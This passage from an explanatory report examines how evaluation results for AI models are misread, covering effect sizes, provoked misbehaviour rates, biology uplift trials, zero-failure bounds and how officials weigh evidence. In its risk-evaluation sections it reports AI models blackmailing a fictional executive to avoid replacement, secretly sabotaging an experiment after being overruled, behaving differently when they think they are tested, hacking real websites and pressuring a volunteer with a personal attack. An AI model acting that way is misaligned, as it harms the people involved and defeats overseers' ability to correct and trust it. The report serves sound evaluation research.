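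The lead is also more certain when the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, because less of the difference between their scores can be due to chance. The z value rises from 3.6 with no correlation to about 5.1 at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 14 at the maximum possible correlation. A reader who mistook z for a measure of effect size would think the lead had roughly quadrupled, although it is 2 points in every case.

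### Beyond the boulder game

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one imaginary game, one effect size and one kind of payoff. The payoff matters because the winner took the whole prize, whether they won by one metre or thirty. If the game had paid by the metre, a player would have needed to know only the average advantage of 4 metres, and a precise estimate of it would have been valuable.

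However, the payoff can't explain why people thought they would win so often, because a 57% chance of winning is the same whatever the prize. Enjoyment of winning wasn't the main reason for the high offers either, since 68% of participants in the first experiment said they had considered only the prize money.

Studies with other tasks have found similar problems. The trainee teachers in Merk and colleagues' study overestimated a probability of superiority when they judged real reading scores. In *Graphs of averages exaggerate and sow disagreement*, participants looked at charts of averages and sketched the individual data points they thought were behind them. Across 40 replications, they exaggerated the effects whatever the subject, the type of chart or their level of education. Showing the individual points along with the average greatly reduced the exaggeration.

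In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) used a fantasy sports game with eight effect sizes and real bonuses of up to about $3. Participants judged how often a new player would improve their team's score and whether the player was worth the cost. Most said they had looked at how far apart the two sets of predicted scores were on the chart, without allowing for how widely each set was spread.

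This habit can also make a large effect look small. In Kale and colleagues' charts, a player who improved the score 95% of the time raised the average by about 25 points when scores varied a lot, but by only about 8 when they varied little. On the same axis, the second improvement looks much smaller, though it is just as reliable. Whether readers overestimate or underestimate an effect therefore depends on the design of the chart. Kale and colleagues also found that the charts that led to the best estimates of effect size did not lead to the best decisions, so better estimates may not be enough to improve readers' choices.

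Policymakers often have good reason to care about averages. If a government service answers 10 million questions a year, replacing a model that gets 80% right with one that gets 82% right means 200,000 more correct answers, assuming the questions resemble those on the test. Dismissing the better model because its probability of superiority is only 51% would be a mistake.

An average is not enough when the distribution of gains and losses matters. *Variability Matters* (Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller, 2020) gives four examples in which accounting for variability changes the conclusion suggested by the average. Suppose an AI assistant cuts working time by 10% on average, but half the staff save 50% and the other half take 30% longer. An employer who saw only the average might require everyone to use the assistant, when it would be better to let the people it slows down work without it.

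These findings don't justify leaving out confidence intervals, and Kim and colleagues say they don't recommend it. Without an interval or the number of questions, a reader who saw scores of 82% and 80% couldn't tell whether the lead was real. Zhang and colleagues found that experts judged effects more accurately when charts showed both the precision of the averages and the variability of individual outcomes. On average, the experts' other impressions of the research stayed the same.

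## Misreading the results of risk evaluations

Unlike capability evaluations, which test for things people want AI models to do, risk evaluations often test for things people hope will never happen, so testers must either provoke the behaviour or search a very large number of conversations for it. Provoking it produces high rates, which readers mistake for rates in ordinary use, while searching for it produces low rates, which they mistake for zero. In trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, so few participants succeed that the results are often consistent with both a large effect and no effect.

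### The blackmail experiment

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor during a test. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at an invented company, with a goal to pursue. The emails showed that the company was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Testers ran the scenario 100 times with each model.

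Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The median across the 16 models was 79%, and four models did so in 15% of runs or fewer.

The researchers had built the scenario to produce this behaviour. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they closed off honest alternatives, for example by implying that nobody who could overrule the executive was reachable. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail. When they removed only the conflict, the blackmail rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to about zero, while the rate for Claude Opus 4 fell only to 86%. A different scenario can therefore completely change a model's figure.

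To turn a provoked rate into a rate in ordinary use, a reader would need to know how often the provoking situation arises:

rate in use = (share of conversations like the test × rate in the test) + (share of other conversations × rate in those)

Suppose one conversation in 10 million resembles the blackmail scenario, and no other conversation leads to blackmail. A 96% blackmail rate in the test would then mean about one attempt per 10 million conversations. Nobody has measured how many real conversations resemble the scenario, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

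The rate of harmful behaviour could also be higher in real use than in a test. In a 500-run variant of the blackmail experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that models behave worse outside tests, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But the result doesn't support the idea that models attempted blackmail only because they thought they were in a test.

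#### How the press reported it

Journalists mostly got the numbers right but often left out the test conditions, especially in headlines. In the body of *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, Zeff (2025) noted that Anthropic considered blackmail unlikely and uncommon. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, discussed an even more artificial version of the test and mentioned "simulations" only below the title. Fortune (2025) had earlier quoted Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means".

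Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, mentioned the threat to the models in the headline and quoted the researchers' caveats at length, but gave 79% as the lowest rate of any model. That was the median of the 16 models, and seven had lower rates. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's page opens with a chart of only five models, all at 79% or higher, and doesn't chart all 16 until much later.

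Some coverage of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 left out a different detail, the extent of the models' help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted the company's finding that in some tests its models had knowingly supported serious crimes, including efforts towards chemical weapons, "in small ways". The opening summary of NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* omitted those words and stated that the AI had "assisted in chemical weapon development". If its readers are like the people who read about the mathematics curriculum with no effect size, many will have assumed that the models helped a lot.

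#### Provoked rates in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, an AI agent on a fictional research project had objected to an experiment, but its managers had decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs (55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34% to 74%). One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did.

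Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models. They also refined the scenario mainly against two models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find a version that provokes the behaviour in that model.

In another of their tests, changing one sentence in the prompt greatly changed the error rate. Models had to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, when it had refused on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that developers would use the correct label to train future models not to refuse like this, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said instead that the wrong label would be used this way, it gave the wrong label only 3% of the time. Either figure could be a truthful answer to how often Claude Opus 4.8 mislabels such cases.

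### When a very low rate is a large number

A failure rate of one in 100,000 conversations means 10,000 failures in a billion conversations, even though the rate sounds negligible. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, that rate would produce at least 7,000 failures a week.

A low rate is even less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. An attacker who can automate 100,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

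Readers make the reverse error when they see a large count and assume that it means a lot of harm. Ten thousand failures would matter little if each were a misspelt street name that the user noticed at once. A rate says something about harm only in combination with other figures:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × share not caught × harm per uncaught failure

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the failure could happen. The table compares two invented failures.

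| | Wrong date in a drafted email | Deleted customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 billion drafts | 100 million tasks |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Failures | 1 million | 100 |
| Share not caught in time | 10% | 50% |
| Harm per uncaught failure | $1 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $5 million |

The database failure is a thousand times rarer per task, yet it does 50 times as much harm.

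Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly divides risk into the probability of an event, the expected harm if it happens, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards don't prevent. Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. For a catastrophe involving a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic considered estimates ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. Anthropic summarizes its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low", which Mowshowitz points out have no strict definition.

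#### 133 million exchanges without a filter

The same risk report disclosed a mistake that shows why readers need all four figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical misuse did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access.

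The headline gives only the exposure. An AI model that Anthropic later used to search the conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from people whose job was to test the models by attempting misuse. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A search tool that wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in 100,000 would produce 1,330 flags from 133 million exchanges, even if every exchange were innocent. A reader who saw only the figure of 1,197 might mistakenly imagine more than a thousand attempts to build weapons. The 62 remaining transcripts amount to about one per 2 million exchanges. Whether that rate is as negligible as it sounds depends on how many dangerous conversations the search missed and how bad the worst of them was. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world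 risk, but it also concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

Mowshowitz discusses another case in which detection failed. In one of Anthropic's own evaluations, AI models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three of those cases, or about one in 47,000, they hacked real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, so its count of known incidents would have been zero before then.

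### Uplift trials

Suppose 2% of people complete a dangerous task without AI and 5% complete it with AI. Evaluators could report the uplift as "2.5 times" or "3 percentage points", but a reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell that 95% of the people with AI still failed.

The ratio and the absolute gain can also rank threats differently. If AI raised a skilled team's success rate from 40% to 50%, the ratio would be only 1.25, but the gain would be 10 percentage points, more than three times the novices' gain. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), governments may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, yet even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

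In a small trial, the difference and the ratio between two success rates are also very uncertain. With 100 people in each group, success rates of 2% and 5% mean two successes and five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points for the difference and from about 0.5 to 12.6 for the ratio. Such a trial can't distinguish an AI model that halves people's chances of success from one that multiplies them by twelve.

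#### Two trials with opposite headlines

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI models from 2025 helped novices with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the eight-week trial, which had 153 participants working in a real laboratory. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

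People with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although the main result, taken alone, looks like a small disadvantage for AI. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 gave modest help and that a very large effect on such tasks was unlikely.

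Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated the uplift and underestimated how hard the work was. The result mainly shows that eight weeks was too short for almost everyone, but readers who shared the forecasters' expectations might take it to mean that AI is useless in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. The reported figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose by at least 12 percentage points, from about 5% to a little over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy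 with AI.

The two trials used overlapping sets of AI models, but one found no significant uplift and the other found a fourfold gain. The results don't contradict each other, because answering questions about biology is different from handling cells and equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. A reader who saw only one of the two headlines would have a poor idea of what AI could do for a novice.

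### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect. Many readers take it to mean that there is no effect, which is a much stronger claim.

How much a reader can learn from a null result depends on the trial's statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. The laboratory trial's researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size.

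Suppose a reader started out thinking it equally likely that AI had no effect and that it doubled the odds. If it had no effect, the trial would give a non-significant result about 95% of the time. On learning only that the result was not significant, the reader should raise the probability of no effect from 50% to:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64) ≈ 60%

That is a small change for eight weeks of work by 153 people, and many of the other trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials, including one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, neither of which found significant uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) worded its result more carefully, reporting that GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was not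 large enough to be conclusive.

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a trial needs about 590 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which would raise the number to about 1,000. A stricter threshold protects readers from false claims that AI is useful, but in a risk evaluation it also makes a real danger easier to miss, so a reader who treats "not significant" as "safe" will be wrong more often. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that researchers emphasize effect sizes and confidence intervals over whether a result is significant.

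The conclusion drawn from a November 2026 trial went further than the data allowed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people spent five hours on a hypothetical planning exercise, ten using a model called Beam and ten using Kimi K3 Max Reasoning. Beam users scored 0.4 on average and Kimi users 6.6, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not significant, yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

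Everyone in the study used AI, so the study couldn't measure uplift over working without AI. The low scores are some evidence that most novices would make no progress in five hours with either model. But when one of ten participants scores above zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of novices who would do so runs from 0.3% to 45%.

### What zero failures can rule out

Testers often report that a model never misbehaved. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

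(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 300 trials therefore leaves an upper bound of about 1%. The table shows what different numbers of clean trials leave open.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140 million |
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |

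(The rule slightly overstates the bound for very small samples. For 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.)

Ten models never secretly interfered in Lynch and colleagues' scenario, in 20 runs each. If all ten have the same rate of interference, the 200 runs together give an upper bound of 1.5% on that rate. But models differ, and for any one of them, 20 runs without interference are consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

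The upper bound is also too low if testers miss some of the failures. If they notice only half, 300 trials without a detected failure leave an upper bound of 2%. The rule also applies only to situations like the ones tested. Running one scenario 300 times gives a good estimate for that scenario but almost no information about others. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model might therefore behave well in every trial because it recognises the test, and more trials of the same kind would not fix that.

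### Alarm or false reassurance

People who study these results disagree about whether it is worse to be alarmed by behaviour that testers provoked or to be reassured by tests too weak to find a problem.

Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that AI models in such experiments no longer seem to act independently once one examines their training and instructions. Researchers also have a reason to look for dramatic behaviour, since it attracts attention and funding. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* (Edwards, 2025) adds that sensational coverage makes ordinary design flaws look like deliberate cunning.

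The best reason to worry about excessive alarm is that a high rate of misbehavior can reflect the testers' persistence as well as the model's tendencies. Testers who keep changing a prompt until a model misbehaves will probably get a high rate eventually. Readers who treat that rate as a forecast may demand safeguards against an elaborate plot and neglect a faulty permission setting that is far more likely to cause damage. If the forecast fails to come true, they may ignore the next warning.

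The blogger Nostalgebraist called the blackmail research "deeply, offensively unserious work". Mowshowitz quotes this in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. He agrees with some of the objections but thinks they hold the research to an unreasonable standard.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial tests. A crash test is also contrived, but it shows what happens to a car that hits a concrete wall, even though it doesn't estimate how often drivers hit one. However rare its scenario may be, the blackmail experiment likewise showed that the safety training of 2025 could fail under pressure, and that a direct instruction not to exploit personal affairs only reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

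Those who worry more about reassurance can also point out that it has often proved premature. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real cases of this kind of misbehaviour. A year later, Lynch and colleagues could cite an AI agent that had published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its code, to pressure the volunteer into accepting it. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models automating research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. That month Anthropic also rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as very low, then raised the rating to low after it discovered the missing filters.

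When a harm is irreversible, false reassurance is worse than a false alarm. Further tests can correct a false alarm, but people may discover a missed danger only when it happens. When a harm is minor and reversible, a false alarm can easily do more damage than false reassurance. In both cases, a 96% rate in an evaluation is not a rate in ordinary use, and 20 clean runs do not prove safety.

Alarm about one scenario can also lead to false reassurance later, because developers work on the scenario that made the news. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had traced the blackmail mainly to training text that portrays AI as evil and was trying to correct for it. Lynch and colleagues note that the company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. A reader who took 96% as the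 size of the danger in 2025 could easily take a near-zero rate on the same tests as a sign that the danger has passed. Yet the new scenarios provoked other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models, including Anthropic's.

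## How officials turn the size of an effect into a decision

Officials can read a result correctly and still give its size too much or too little weight when they decide what to do. The best evidence on this error comes from experiments in which government staff judged social programmes, not AI models.

### How much more officials would pay for a bigger effect

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 US federal employees to value hypothetical government programmes. The participants came from 22 agencies, mostly held high-ranking posts, and used evidence about programmes in their work. Each read short descriptions of six programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would still fund each one, from a list ranging from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

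Each description gave three facts that determine a programme's total impact: how many people it reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the measured outcome was the one that mattered or only a step towards it. Toma and Bell varied these facts at random, so that some versions had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest.

They measured impact in person-years. Suppose an advertisement for a health group reaches 1 million people and gets an extra 10% of them to click. If 1 in 100 of those people joins the group and benefits for a year, the impact is 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1, or 1,000 person-years.

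The elasticity of value with respect to impact is roughly the percentage by which a programme's value rises when its impact rises by 1%. For larger changes:

increase in value = (increase in impact)^elasticity

Elasticity here compares the increase in a programme's perceived value with the increase in its impact, both expressed as multiples, so a tenfold increase is 10. With an elasticity of 1, a programme with ten times the impact is worth ten times as much. The officials' elasticity was 0.33. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the American public, it was 0.21, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

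| Impact multiplied by | Officials' valuation multiplied by | Public's valuation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 4.3 |

(Toma and Bell write that a 100% increase in impact raised officials' valuations by 33%, but that shortcut works only for small changes. For a doubling, the formula gives 26%.)

An elasticity this low leads to inconsistent prices per person-year. An official who would pay at most $3 million for 1,000 person-years values each one at $3,000. With an elasticity of 0.33, the same official would pay at most about $29 million for a million person-years, or $29 each.

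Officials responded more to how long the effects lasted (0.58) than to the number of people reached (0.24) or the type of outcome (0.23). Toma and Bell suggest that days and years are easier to grasp. The most responsive quarter of officials raised their valuations roughly in proportion to impact, while the least responsive quarter gave almost the same value to programmes whose impact differed a thousandfold. Officials who judged programmes in their own policy area responded more strongly.

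A weak response may not be a mistake. An official may gain politically from launching any new programme, whatever its size, or may doubt that a programme for millions of people would work as well as a small one. Toma and Bell told participants to assume each programme would run exactly as described, but some may have doubted it anyway. When they asked another 250 members of the public how much a tenfold rise in impact should raise a programme's value, the most common answer was tenfold. This suggests that people respond less to impact than they think they should, although Toma and Bell did not report the officials' answer to this question. Real funding decisions take longer and involve more people, so the elasticity outside the experiment could be higher or lower.

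### Two aids that strengthened the response

Toma and Bell also tested two ways of making the programmes easier to judge. One put two versions of the same programme side by side, with the highest-impact version always next to a weaker one. The other converted each total cost on the list into an annual cost per person who benefited. For the health group, a total cost of $3 million would appear with $3,000 per person. Participants could have worked out the cost per person themselves from the description.

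| Presentation | Officials' elasticity | Public's elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Cost per person | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Both aids | Not tested | 0.60 |

When a programme's impact was ten times larger, officials valued it about twice as much without an aid and three to four times as much with either aid. This is good evidence that the weak response came partly from the difficulty of the task, because an aid that adds no information shouldn't change what people want. Both aids worked mainly by lowering valuations of weak programmes, while valuations of the strongest programmes hardly changed.

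The side-by-side format helped people more with seeing which programme was better than with judging how much better it was. Participants clearly distinguished the strongest version from the weaker one beside it, but distinguished less among the three weaker levels.

Using either aid did not seem to make officials more responsive when they later valued a programme without it. The estimates for officials are imprecise, and the one for the cost-per-person figure is consistent with the whole benefit carrying over, but the larger public sample showed no carry-over either. Toma and Bell therefore recommend building such aids into the documents that officials use to make decisions, rather than using them to train officials beforehand.

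An aid can also direct attention to the wrong thing. Toma and Bell's aid may have led officials to give more weight to how long effects lasted even for programmes where duration mattered less, though this result was not statistically significant.

### When effect size outweighs the quality of the evidence

For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 American city and county employees in November 2025. Each employee saw four tables, each comparing two hypothetical programmes (to reduce evictions, for example), and said which, if either, they would recommend. The tables covered 15 features of each programme and its evaluation. The researchers varied every feature at random (a conjoint experiment), so they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

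| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| From no effect to a large effect | +28 percentage points |
| From unfavourable to favourable political conditions | +8.9 |
| From high to low cost | +5.7 |
| From a non-significant to a significant result | +4.2 |
| From 20 to 5,000 participants | +3.2 |
| From a focus group to a randomized experiment | +2.2 (not significant) |

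Participants found a large effect about as persuasive when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomized experiment. Treating the two alike is a serious mistake, because a focus group can't show what would have happened without the programme. Participants also rated the evidence for a programme as more trustworthy when the effect was large, although the evaluation was otherwise the same. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect and estimate it at 0.33 standard deviations.

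Officials were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table expressed it as a percentage change instead of in percentage points or standard deviations. In the eviction scenario, the baseline rate was 6% and the standard deviation was 3 percentage points, so a fall of half a standard deviation meant a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 25%. The instructions gave participants the baseline and the standard deviation, so they could have converted between units, but many were apparently still swayed by the bigger-looking number.

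Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and more than three-quarters of the participants were frontline staff or lower-level managers. The results may not hold for senior officials or elected politicians.

### Why the two experiments are compatible

An official can choose between programmes by knowing only which is better, but valuing them also requires knowing how much better it is. Suppose two programmes cost the same and one has ten times the impact. An official with an elasticity of 0.33 values the better one 2.1 times as highly, which is enough to choose it every time. They would make a mistake only when deciding how much to spend on it. The same person can therefore respond strongly to size in Spohn and colleagues' task and too weakly in Toma and Bell's.

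The conjoint experiment always showed two programmes side by side, which probably helped as well. The experiments also varied different things. Spohn and colleagues changed how much a programme improved the outcome, from nothing to a large effect. Toma and Bell's programmes all had some benefit, and their impact varied mostly with the number of people, the duration and the type of outcome. No experiment has yet had the same officials do both tasks with the same programmes.

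In real decisions, other considerations may outweigh effect size. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to letters, emails and other messages to residents. Cities later adopted 17% of the messages in the bottom third by effect size and 38% of those in the top third. With only about 24 trials in each third, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −4 to +45 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with no response to effect size, but also with an even stronger response than in the conjoint experiment.

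The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities that had been doing so adopted the new version 67% of the time, compared with 12% when the message was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organizational inertia. City employees said that stronger evidence would be among the least helpful ways to get successful messages adopted, and that support from their leaders would help much more.

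### How Brazilian officials revised their expectations

In the experiments on valuing and choosing programmes, officials took the stated effect as given. In practice, they also have their own expectations. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured these expectations in an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors. The officials first estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. They expected an average gain of 0.42 standard deviations, but their estimates varied widely.

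The officials could then offer tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real trial. They offered an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% offered something. Most participants got the result regardless of their offer, so the researchers could also see how less interested officials reacted to it.

On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their expectation to the trial's result, so w in the updating formula was about one-third. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 and read about a gain of 0.1 would end up at 0.3. Hjort and colleagues couldn't say whether officials moved too little, because they didn't ask how certain the officials were. About 28% of officials didn't change their estimate at all, and 15% moved away from the result, although some of this may be rounding, since they could answer only in steps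 of 0.1.

The officials gave more weight to larger trials, but not nearly enough. In the updating formula, w / (1 − w) equals s² / e², and e², the squared standard error, is inversely proportional to the number of participants. A trial in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130. If the trials differed only in size, w / (1 − w) should have been 11 times as large for the Colombian trial, but it was only 1.8 times as large. The officials also offered only 9% more for results from large trials than for results from small ones.

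Vivalt and Coville (2023) similarly found, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, that officials paid little attention to the width of confidence intervals. They also found that people updated more on good news than on bad. Hjort and colleagues did not find this bias, so the evidence for it is mixed.

New information can change policy as well as beliefs. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 32%. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial. Every session presented the same findings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger effect would have persuaded more mayors.

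Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, surveyed American state officials about small cash incentives to open a college savings account. The officials had overestimated the effect of these incentives. When they learned that a trial had found almost no effect, they lowered their expectations, but they also became less keen on policy experiments in general. Officials who expect too much of an AI safeguard might likewise lose interest in testing safeguards after one poor result.

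### What carries over to AI

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that policymakers increasingly rely on benchmark results to justify claims about a model's capability, risk and readiness for release.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) says that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. For such decisions, officials compare a result with a threshold or a previous model, and rarely have to give it a monetary value. We can therefore only infer how far the findings about social programmes apply.

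Officials can turn the size of an effect into a decision by setting a threshold. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model helps 20% of novices complete a dangerous task. Models that help 21% and 60% would need the same safeguards, while one that helps 19% would need no extra ones. Officials need a good sense of magnitude to set the threshold and decide how strict the safeguards should be, but not to apply the rule.

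Their weak response to sample size is probably more dangerous here. An official who gives 20 clean test runs nearly as much weight as 300,000 could approve a model that nobody has tested properly. If the halo effect also applies to AI, an alarming result from a poor test may seem more trustworthy than it is. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing results for each question would let officials check what a benchmark measures and how much weight its score deserves, though this would help only officials who examine those results.

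Comparing a new model with its predecessor resembles Toma and Bell's side-by-side aid. It should help officials see which model is more capable, but help them less in judging how large the difference is. Such comparisons can also hide gradual change. If each of five successive models is 20% more likely than the last to help with a dangerous task, no single increase looks dramatic, yet the fifth model is about 2.5 times as likely to help as the model before the first.

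Converting results into a single figure, such as expected harm per year, is harder for AI than for social programmes. Toma and Bell could calculate an exact cost per person because they had invented all the inputs. A single figure for a biological catastrophe would be as uncertain as Anthropic's probability estimates, which vary widely. The method suits common failures better, because testers can measure how often they happen and how much harm they cause.

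When governments fund safeguards or testing, the right amount to spend isn't always proportional to the risk. If the first $1 million removes most of a danger, a danger ten times as large may not justify ten times the spending.

Researchers have interviewed policy staff about summaries of AI evaluations, but no published experiment appears to have tested how officials judge the results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which most local policymakers felt inadequately informed about AI, but the surveys didn't test how they interpret evidence. *Policymakers Lab* describes a University of Warwick panel of public servants and politicians who answer short research surveys. Researchers could show such a panel the same misbehaviour rate, measured over either 20 or 20,000 runs, with or without the previous model's rate, and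 ask what safeguards each result calls for.

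## Reporting conventions that would reduce misreading

Evaluators could prevent many misreadings by printing a few more facts beside each number. Since 2025, several groups have proposed standards for reporting AI evaluations, but these mostly help specialists check how testers arrived at a result. They are much less useful to an official or journalist who wants to know whether the result is large.

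### What current standards ask for

Evaluation Cards, an online tool that Reuel and colleagues built in 2026, collects published results and shows readers what information is missing. To design it, the team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and sorted the 730 recommendations in them by theme. Only 23 (3%) were mainly about how to present and interpret results.

The team also interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or work on policy. All the policy interviewees said that policy staff need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The tool therefore opens in a plain-language mode, with short notes on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. It explains the score in one sentence: "Higher scores rank higher." This tells a reader comparing 60% with 70% which model is ahead, but not how far ahead it is. One interviewee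 called the time saved "huge", but the interviews didn't test whether anyone judged a result more accurately.

The checklist behind the tool also includes the meaning of the score, any floor or ceiling, a natural comparison, and the result testers expected before running the test. Developers and benchmark makers rarely publish this information. For half of the 635 benchmarks in the tool, at least 89% of the documentation is missing, and none has a link to a preregistration (a public plan dated before the test).

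A model's score can depend on who reports it. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the same 500 mathematics problems. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared data format that would help explain such gaps by recording who ran a test, with what settings, and what the metric means. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes publishing every answer to every question, and its archive holds 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Neither proposal covers how to describe a difference in words, but question-level data would let anyone work out details that a summary left out, such as how many questions only the newer model got right.

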